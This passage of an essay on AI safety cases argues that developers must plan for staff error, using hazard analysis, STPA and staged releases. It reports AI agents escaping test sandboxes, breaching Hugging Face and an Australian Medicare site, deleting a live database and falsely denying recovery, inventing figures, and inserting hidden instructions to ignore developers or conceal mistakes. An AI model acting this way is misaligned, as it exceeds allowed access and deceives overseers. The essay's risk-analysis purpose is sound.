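- A safety researcher tests an agent in an environment that is supposed to be isolated. The agent's account has too many permissions and an open internet connection. It finds passwords and confidential code, sends credentials outside the company and establishes itself where staff can't shut it down.
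- An engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a system close to live services. The change passes its automatic checks and comes with a plausible summary, so a colleague approves it. When traffic next rises, the new settings bring down much of Google Cloud, along with the payment firms, airlines and hospitals that use it.
- A security engineer in a hurry gives an AI tool broad access so that it can repair a vulnerability. The repair passes its tests but creates a subtler weakness, which outsiders find and exploit.

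Staff can create the same danger by turning off the steps where a person confirms an action, giving a careless instruction such as "do whatever it takes", or misunderstanding what the agent can access.

The engineer's coding agent needs only the ability to write and modify code. The agents in the other two examples also need hacking skills, and the one that escapes must also be able to plan over a long period. Barrett and colleagues list stealth and situational awareness as helpful in all three examples but necessary in none. So even if DeepMind's tests were accurate about what Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked, severe harm would still be possible in these ways.

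The reviewers judged all three examples "moderately plausible" if no safeguards are added, though this is not a quantitative estimate. The coding example is the most believable because Google Cloud's outage in June 2025 followed much the same course after a policy change with blank fields. The escape example requires the agent to succeed at many more steps.

They also concluded that human error should be "expected as a baseline assumption". The error rates in simulated control rooms support this conclusion. If a company sets up 10,000 agent tasks a year and staff get the permissions wrong in 0.3% of them, 30 agents a year will have access they shouldn't. A safety case that assumes no such errors assumes something few workplaces have ever achieved.

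Many employees have access to files and systems they don't need, and it rarely matters because they have no reason to use it. But an AI agent that can't complete a task the obvious way may try any other access it has, including permissions nobody remembers granting. Unneeded access that would have been harmless for years with a person in the job could therefore cause problems on an agent's first day.

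### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his account, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives after he had told it to make no more changes without permission. It also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

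People contributed to the failure mostly through the design. Replit had let an agent that was still developing an app reach live data, and Lemkin relied on a written instruction where he needed a technical block. The agent ran a destructive command against that instruction and then gave false information about the damage. It is not known why it ran the command. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not it is true.

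Something close to the reviewers' example of a badly isolated test environment happened within three months of their report. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code. The agents were trying to solve a test question, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. People had failed to isolate the environment properly, and the agents found a way out and used it. Anthropic also found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing, and Google's Gemini got into several systems by guessing login details, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

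After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its records for similar behaviour. On 11 August it discovered that an unreleased model had entered part of an Australian government website on 18 June. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the model a question about public spending on medicines. When the site blocked access to some of the information, the model got round the restriction, opened files that were not public and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

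ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the non-public material included aggregate statistics and file names. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, and apologised for the access and for its response.

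The AI agent appears to have broken in without being told to, but OpenAI's staff had let it work on the live internet, where a wrong action could affect strangers. They took 54 days to notice the breach and another 30 to report it, by e-mail to a public mailbox. The Australian government's systems did not detect the intrusion, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes messages between officials that revealed delays in Canberra.

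When Albanese announced the breach, the public did not know how the agent had got in or what it had written to the server. There is also no known mistake by one employee, such as a wrong setting, that would make this a clear example of the reviewers' pathway. Giving a test agent internet access may have been a deliberate choice that seemed reasonable at the time. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the breaches were "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

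In the Medicare case, OpenAI could use its records to find out what an agent had done weeks earlier, and Kwon said the company was reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. Few employers could reconstruct an employee's work like that. Even so, the agent's actions went unnoticed for almost eight weeks, although OpenAI had strong reasons to watch closely. A typical employee fraud lasts longer, at 12 months, but detection after eight weeks would still come far too late to stop an agent that was doing serious damage.

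In September 2026 OpenAI published six more reports of unexpected behaviour. For five of them, the accounts in IT-Online and Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* let readers distinguish what people did from what the AI system did.

| Case | People's part | The AI system's part |
|---|---|---|
| Shared spreadsheet | Set up the file system wrongly, so agents working together could not open each other's files | Put the spreadsheet on a public file-sharing site |
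| County earnings figures | Outsiders had left working access keys in public code | Used a key without permission, then invented the figures and named a false source |
| Sizes of lakes | A user asked for a web citation for an answer the agent had calculated itself | Uploaded its own file to the internet in order to cite it, without asking |
| Message board | Gave separate training runs access to the same software repository | Used the repository to pass requests and notes between runs |
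| Task summaries | None apparent | Added unrelated instructions to 27 summaries of its own work, including one to ignore the developer's messages |

The spreadsheet case fits the reviewers' pathway best. Someone misconfigured the file system, and the agents' workaround exposed the file to the public. The request about lakes was a slightly careless instruction at worst. The altered summaries had no apparent human cause, and OpenAI had no clear explanation for them, so better habits among staff would not have prevented every case.

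OpenAI warned that the reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. Its new reporting framework allows it to publish a case before establishing the cause, so some of these explanations may change. In October it disclosed four more cases, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not find or disclose them until months after they happened.

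None of these incidents is known to have come near the threshold for severe harm. They don't show that an employee's error will lead an AI system to cause a disaster, just as the two deaths linked to Optus don't show that a phone outage will kill 100 people. But they do support the reviewers' baseline assumption, because organisations that specialise in AI, and know its risks better than most of their customers do, repeatedly gave agents access they later regretted.

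Ordinary oversight has a good record partly because employees rarely try to get round it. AI agents seem to try more readily, at least in small matters. According to Mediafax, OpenAI's monitoring during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol found instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it checked. For the newer GPT-6 Astra the figure was 0.27%, so developers may be able to reduce it. Employees hide mistakes too, and hiding a mistake is much less serious than sabotage. Still, controls that have worked on staff may not work as well on AI systems that try to get round them more often.

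## How a safety argument should treat human error

DeepMind's premise makes a safety case depend on oversight that catches almost every dangerous act. Engineers in older industries usually assume instead that people will make mistakes. They list the mistakes that could matter and arrange the work so that most of them do little damage. An argument built this way supports a weaker claim than that people cannot cause severe harm, but outsiders can check it.

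### Listing the acts that matter

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, define a hazard as a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. Engineers work back from each hazard to the human and technical failures that could lead to it, and add controls until no single failure is enough to cause it. They often record each hazard's causes, consequences and severity in a hazard log. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind's paper contained no such log and no argument that its list of threats was complete.

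People can start harm, make it worse or fail to stop it. CrowdStrike's staff started an outage by releasing a faulty file. Knight's engineers increased the firm's losses by removing the new code from the servers where it worked, and Optus's staff failed to follow up an alert. Omissions like the one at Optus are easy to leave out of a log, because an analyst who lists what people do at work will miss what they might neglect to do. For a company that uses AI agents, the log should cover at least giving an agent access it doesn't need, approving its work without reading it, muting its alerts and hesitating to shut it down.

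System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on Nancy Leveson's work at MIT, helps analysts find omissions as well as wrong actions. The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what gives commands, what they control, and what information comes back, and asks when each command would be unsafe. Google engineers list four possibilities in a 2024 article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals: someone doesn't give a command that the situation requires, gives a wrong one, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

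### An engineer who should undo a software release

*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) applies the method to a routine decision at Google. After a new version of a service goes live, an on-call engineer can order a rollback to the previous version. The engineer sees error reports, the timing of the release and customer complaints. If there are errors and they began with the new version, the engineer should order the rollback.

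The order to roll back can be unsafe in several ways:

- The engineer doesn't give it while the new version is harming customers.
- The engineer gives it when the previous version has a security flaw or no longer works with the current database.
- The engineer gives it too late.
- The engineer stops the rollback partway. Google changes versions in stages, for example on 1% of the service, then 10%, then all of it, so some customers would still have the faulty version.

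The last step is to work out why each of these might happen. For the first, Thomas and colleagues look for causes in four places.

| Where the problem lies | How harm could continue |
|---|---|
| The engineer's decision | The errors are visible, but no customer has complained, or the engineer doubts that the rollback will work |
| The information | The monitoring is down, or it checks parts of the service that still work |
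| The path of the command | A freeze on changes blocks the rollback, or the release system has failed too |
| The service's response | A second engineer has to approve the rollback, or the old version needs a database that no longer exists |

Only the first row concerns the engineer's judgement, so better training would not fix the other three problems. The last row includes a safeguard. A company may require a second engineer's approval to prevent bad changes, but this can also delay fixing one that has already been made.

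Thomas and colleagues report that engineers using STPA found seven critical flaws in 26 hours, in a design that the company had already approved. Leveson and Thomas (2018) write in the *STPA Handbook* that, in all the comparisons made, STPA found every cause that older methods found, and more. These claims come from people who developed or promote the method, and we can't tell from the number of flaws found how many were missed. But finding even one critical flaw before release is worth 26 hours of work.

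### The method applied to an AI coding agent

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA and two related methods to study a coding agent inside a company that builds advanced AI. The paper models a generic company, based on public documents, in which a safety team oversees a software engineer who uses the agent to change the company's code.

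One unsafe act they found is that the safety team shuts the agent down too late, after it has done something harmful. This could happen even if everyone follows the rules, because someone who sees the need for a shutdown has to go through a slow approval procedure, or because the warning is waiting in a queue. A test of the model's abilities would not reveal either problem, because both lie in the organisation around it.

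Carlucci and colleagues also compared AI developers' published safety frameworks with what a complete system of control would need. The frameworks identified someone with authority to expand the use of a model early, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. They also didn't name who could pause or restrict a model. If the developers have assigned these powers internally, a safety case should name who holds them.

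The study did not confirm that any of these problems occurs in practice. Its list of scenarios came partly from a language model, and other analysts might have produced a different list. Two of its authors had worked on the external review of DeepMind's case, so the two papers are not fully independent. The study is therefore most useful as a set of questions for a developer to answer from its own records.

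### Foreseeable misuse

Makers of medical devices can't leave a predictable error out of their analysis by calling it the user's fault. The international standard ISO 14971 requires them to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. This covers more than using one's access for a forbidden purpose. It includes, for example, a nurse turning down an alarm because it keeps sounding for no reason.

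A companion standard on usability, IEC 62366-1, counts errors as part of a device's normal use. Manufacturers must identify the tasks in which an error could cause harm and test the finished design with people like its real users. For example, a nurse entering a dose of 10.0 on a pump might miss the decimal point and enter 100. The manufacturer has to consider whether the pump should ask for confirmation or refuse such a dose, and can't just reply that the nurse should have been careful. The standard excludes deliberate violations that no reasonable design of the controls could prevent, and leaves those to other parts of the safety analysis.

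Article 9 of the EU's AI Act applies the same principle to AI systems classed as high-risk, such as many used in recruitment or medical devices. Providers must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The article would not usually cover a coding agent that an AI company uses internally, but it's hard to see why predictable mistakes should receive more attention in a recruitment tool than in an agent that can change software used by billions of people.

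Under this approach, a developer can't assume that staff will follow the access policy. If engineers commonly reuse passwords or approve changes without reading them, the developer has to assume in the safety case that they will do the same when using the system.

### Why some industries limit the credit for human action

After listing the possible errors, a company should limit how much it relies on people to catch them. Chemical plants and refineries have such a limit for alarms, such as one that sounds when pressure rises so that an operator can close a valve. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in these industries, allows a plant to claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from its ordinary control system, including the operator's response to that system's alarms. However well trained the operator is, the designers have to assume that the response fails at least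 one time in ten. To claim more, they have to build the alarm to the stricter requirements for safety systems and justify what they expect of the operator.

The limit is low because the response has many parts. The sensor has to work, the operator has to notice this alarm among others, understand it and choose the right action in time, and the valve has to close. Stress also makes failure much more likely. The standard's guidance gives example failure rates of between one in 100 and one in 10,000 for a trained person who is not under stress, and between one in two and certain failure for a person under stress.

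A limit also stops analysts from multiplying error rates until the result is implausibly small. If a company has four checks and each misses one error in 20, multiplying the rates gives a figure of one error in 160,000 getting past all four. Few companies could show that checks by four people in the same office are independent enough to justify that figure.

Nuclear regulators limit such products. In 2005 guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggested that the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not go below about one in 100,000, because hidden links between them are hard to rule out. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation applies a similar limit to equipment. Under its principles, the claimed rate at which backup systems fail together should generally be no lower than one failure in 100,000 demands, and may need to be higher for complex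 or novel systems. These limits are far less strict than the one for alarms because they cover a whole series of human failures or a set of redundant equipment, while the alarm limit covers a single response.

All of these limits are expert judgements. An AI developer could reasonably adopt the tenfold limit for human review until it has its own measurements. A reviewer who misses 22.9% of errors, as in the earlier example of moderate dependence, reduces them by a factor of about 4.4, which is within the limit. But actual review may reduce errors by far less than the limit allows, as the nurses' double-checks did. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can't oversee an AI system properly if they don't feel safe disagreeing with it at work.

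### Designs that make errors harmless

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to reduce risk first through safe design, then through protective measures, and only then through information and training. The EU's AI Act follows a similar order. For software, this means limiting the damage an error can do before adding more people to look for errors.

| Barrier | How it limits an error | How it can fail |
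|---|---|---|
| Least access | People and AI agents can't reach systems they don't need | Exceptions build up and nobody removes them |
| Automatic limit | The system refuses or stops an action beyond a set size | Someone sets the limit wrongly, or it blocks a necessary action |
| Staged release | The error affects a small group first | The fault stays hidden until every group has the change |
| Quick reversal | The harm ends sooner | Nobody notices in time, or the old version no longer works |
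| Added review | A second person may spot the error in advance | The reviewer shares the author's false belief |

A staged release can stop an error that nobody understands, whereas a reviewer has to recognise the error before it does anything. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of the affected computers first, and stopped when they began to crash, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Nobody would have needed to know about the mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs. Similarly, an automatic limit could have stopped Knight's router from trading before anyone found the old code.

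These designs can also cause harm. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft software that prevented pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, where it is dangerous. On one landing, the wheels slid on a very wet runway and the software did not register that the plane was on the ground. The pilots could not use reverse thrust to slow down, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

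A delay isn't much use if nobody is watching during it. The article for USENIX describes a Google program that automatically reduced the computing resources reserved for services that seemed not to need them. In 2021 it received wrong figures for a critical service and planned a large cut. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it sent no notice of the pending change. The cut went ahead and caused a significant outage. A staged release has the same weakness if neither a person nor an automatic check looks at the results of the first stage.

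A company that relies on design is still exposed to human error, because people choose the limits and decide which changes are released in stages. But they can make and test those choices before a crisis, and one good choice protects against many later errors. Review remains useful for faults that do no visible damage at first, such as a security weakness that would pass every stage of a release.

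### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, and all of its inputs are assumptions. It continues the earlier one, in which a company's staff make 10,000 changes a year and 30 are faulty. With moderate dependence between author and reviewer, 6.9 faulty changes get past review. Suppose that one in 1,000 of these could spread everywhere and cause severe harm, and that a staged release fails to stop one in 50 of those. The expected number of disasters a year is

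$$6.9\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{50}\approx 0.00014$$

or about 1.4 in 10,000. When the number is this small, it is almost the same as the chance of at least one disaster in a year.

The company can then see how much the result depends on each part.

| Version of the example | Yearly chance of severe harm |
|---|---|
| As described | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| No review | 6 in 10,000 |
| No staged release | 69 in 10,000 |
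| A second reviewer, moderately dependent on the first | 0.3 in 10,000 |
| Ten times as many changes | 14 in 10,000 |
| A common cause defeats staging for one in ten of the errors that pass review | 8.1 in 10,000 |

Removing the staged release does much more damage than removing the review because we assume that staging misses only one error in 50. A real company would have to demonstrate that rate.

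If a company uses AI agents to make ten times as many changes, its risk also rises tenfold, even if nobody becomes more careless. To keep the risk the same, the company needs to cut the share of errors that get past its barriers to a tenth of what it was. If reviewers become busier and miss more, the risk grows even faster.

The common cause in the last row could be a false belief. Suppose that everyone at the company thinks a certain kind of file is harmless. The reviewer approves it after a glance, and the release team sends it to every machine at once because staging seems unnecessary. For errors of this kind, the chance that staging fails is 1 and not one in 50. If they make up one in ten of the errors that pass review, the average chance that staging fails is

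$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times\frac{1}{50}=0.118$$

The risk is now about six times the original 0.02. Making the staged release better at catching the other errors would hardly help, because most of the remaining risk comes from the shared belief.

The risk estimate depends on what "one case in ten" refers to. If the common cause affected one in ten of all 30 faulty changes and defeated both review and staging each time, three errors a year would get past both barriers, and the risk would be about 23 times the original figure.

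Controls can fail together for reasons other than a shared belief. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a single policy source may set an agent's permissions, review rules and alert thresholds. If the people responsible for that policy gradually relax it under pressure to work faster, all these controls weaken at once. Using copies of one AI model to write, review and release the same change would also create a common cause of failure.

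The remedy is to make the barriers rely on different things. The company in the example could release every file in stages, whatever anyone believes about it, and have an automatic check stop the release if machines begin to crash.

### People who choose the moment

The figure of 1.4 in 10,000 applies only to honest errors. It assumes that faults are spread among changes more or less at random, and that only one in 1,000 could cause a disaster. A saboteur would look for that kind of fault, and could wait for an emergency, when the company suspends its staged release. The chances of one in 1,000 and one in 50 might then both become near certainties.

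Leveson and Thomas write that engineers can calculate failure probabilities only if failures follow a random pattern, and that human and software failures do not. This seems too strong as a claim about all human error, because trained operators misread an instrument at a fairly stable rate across thousands of attempts. But it is right about sabotage, because a saboteur, unlike a faulty valve, can wait until the inspector has gone home.

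Nuclear security planners don't have to estimate how many employees are disloyal, because they assume that someone will attempt an attack. American regulations require nuclear power plants to defend against a specified set of attackers, called the design basis threat, which includes both an insider and outsiders who have help from a knowledgeable employee. Planners then check whether the plant's protection would stop these attackers. Plants commonly require two people to be present for sensitive work, so that an insider would have to deceive or recruit a colleague.

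Another option is to measure how much effort an attack would take. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays testers to get forbidden help from an AI assistant. The developer compares how long the testers need with how long attackers would be willing to spend. If most attackers would give up after a few weeks and getting past the safeguards takes months, the risk is low.

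Effort deters insiders less, because they start with access and knowledge that an outside attacker would need months to acquire. It may deter a misaligned AI agent even less. Effort deters people because they get tired, run out of money or fear discovery while they keep trying, but an agent might have none of these reasons to stop. For an agent, the number of attempts the company would allow before someone stepped in may be a better measure of protection than the time each attempt takes.

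### Why DeepMind set mistakes aside

Shah and colleagues' 2025 paper on DeepMind's approach to safety excludes mistakes by AI systems. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

They give two main reasons. The first is that ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary, as they believe it has for human mistakes. The second is that a company facing an adversary needs defences strong enough to stop deliberate attacks, and these should stop accidents too. They think it "relatively implausible" that a mistake alone would cause severe harm, with two likely exceptions. An AI system might invent a dangerous technology without realising what it could do, or military rivals might use AI in extreme situations despite the risk.

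For mistakes that matter, DeepMind's researchers recommend making AI systems more capable, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, automatically checking each action before it takes effect, and deploying in stages. The last two are barriers that make errors harmless, so the researchers and the older safety industries largely agree about the remedy.

DeepMind's paper divides risk into four areas, and staff error, such as an engineer accidentally giving an agent too much access, doesn't fit neatly into any of them. Misuse requires a user who wants to cause harm, while misalignment and mistakes both concern what the AI system knew. Structural risk excludes harm that one person could have prevented by acting differently. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive and that real cases will often be mixtures, but a researcher who worked through the four areas could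 easily miss staff error.

The argument that strong defences also stop accidents holds for accidents the defences are meant to catch. It fails when the accident is a mistake in the defences themselves, such as leaving a test environment connected to the internet. Shah and colleagues also write that a few actions without hostile intent are rarely enough to cause severe harm. CrowdStrike's single faulty file caused severe harm by the outside reviewers' threshold, though perhaps not by DeepMind's, which is much vaguer and probably higher.

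### A bounded version of the premise

A replacement for DeepMind's premise should state how much risk remains, for which system and under which controls. The table illustrates such a premise for the company in the worked example.

| Part of the claim | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Honest error | The chance that an error in a change to this service causes severe harm is below one in 1,000 a year |
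| Deliberate acts | An employee with an engineer's normal access who tries to cause severe harm would succeed less than 6% of the time |
| Scope | One named service and up to 10,000 changes a year; severe harm means over $1 billion in losses, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident |
| Oversight | A reviewer who did not help to write the change; release to 1%, 10% and then all machines, with an automatic stop; an engineer on call who can reverse a release without asking anyone |
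| Evidence | Planted errors that measure how much reviewers and staging miss; 50 independent test attempts by trusted staff, all of which failed |
| Remaining doubts | The share of errors with a common cause; faults that stay hidden until after the last stage; whether the testers were as capable as a real saboteur |
| The claim ends when | The number of changes passes 10,000 a year; a new AI model starts to write or review them; anyone skips the stages; a serious fault reaches every machine; or six months pass |

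The limit of one in 1,000 allows for the common cause, which raised the estimate to 8.1 in 10,000. The 6% limit is the bound given earlier for 50 failed attempts.

The company would also have to show that its staged release misses no more than one harmful fault in 50. By the rule of three, the staged release would have to stop about 150 faults in a row to show this. Only 6.9 faulty changes a year get past review, so 150 would take about 22 years to occur naturally. The company would have to plant harmless test faults instead.

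To use this version for an AI agent, a developer would show that the same controls apply to the agent's changes, count those changes towards the 10,000, and repeat the deliberate attempts with the agent as the attacker. The developer can then argue that the controls limit the harm from a bad change whoever wrote it, without comparing the agent with the most skilled human deceivers. The developer should call this a control argument.

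The conditions under which a safety claim stops applying matter as much as its numbers. DeepMind's case was meant to cover a model's immediate successors for about four months, but Barrett and colleagues found that this limit was informal and not tied to anything measurable. They recommend stating what would trigger a new assessment and collecting near misses while the system is in use. A new model should also trigger one because, as Carlucci and colleagues note, a company may have tuned its monitoring to the old model's behaviour.

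A trigger also has to come early enough to leave time to correct the problem. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer forecasts its risk a month ahead because a correction might take a month. In the worked example, the estimate of 8.1 in 10,000 is not far below the limit of one in 1,000. If the number of changes grew by 10% a month, the risk would pass that limit in a little over two months, so a review every six months would be too infrequent.

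### Whether such numbers are too precise

A serious objection is that this presents guesses as measurements. Leveson and Thomas give an example from aviation. A manufacturer estimated that its Boeing 787 batteries would vent, or release gas after overheating, once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The estimate implied about a 1 in 100 chance of even one such event by then. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the dangers they had found by likelihood and severity, because a ranking based on the public record would have given "a false impression of quantitative grounding".

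The worked example is open to the same criticism. If its three inputs were each too low by a factor of three, the true risk would be 27 times as high, about 3.7 in 1,000. If each were too high by the same factor, the risk would be about five in a million. The limit of one in 1,000 falls within that range, so a company that had only guessed the inputs could not honestly make the claim.

An argument without numbers still relies on guesses. "Extremely unlikely" is also an estimate, but nobody can tell what probability it means or what would prove it wrong. With numbers, a critic can ask why staging should miss one fault in 50 rather than one in five. The two meanings of "one case in ten" gave a sixfold and a 23-fold increase, a difference that a purely verbal argument would probably have hidden.

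Some conclusions also hold even when the inputs are badly wrong. Making ten times as many changes multiplies the risk by ten, whatever the starting figure, if everything else stays the same. A common cause that affects even a few per cent of the errors that pass review matters more than small improvements to either barrier. Numbers are more reliable for comparisons like these than as proof that a system is safe enough.

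A safety case can fail badly even if it contains no false precision. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Habli and colleagues cite the official review of the accident, published by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009, as a warning that a safety case can become mere paperwork. The review found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They could point to a good record, as DeepMind could with its staff, and this made them less inclined to look hard for what could go wrong.

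When the plausible range includes the limit, a company can collect better data or change the design. In the worked example, the hardest input to measure is the share of errors that could spread everywhere, because disasters are too rare to count. If the company divided its service so that no single change could reach more than a tenth of its machines, it would depend much less on its estimate of that share. It would still have to check that the divisions were really separate, with no shared system connecting them.
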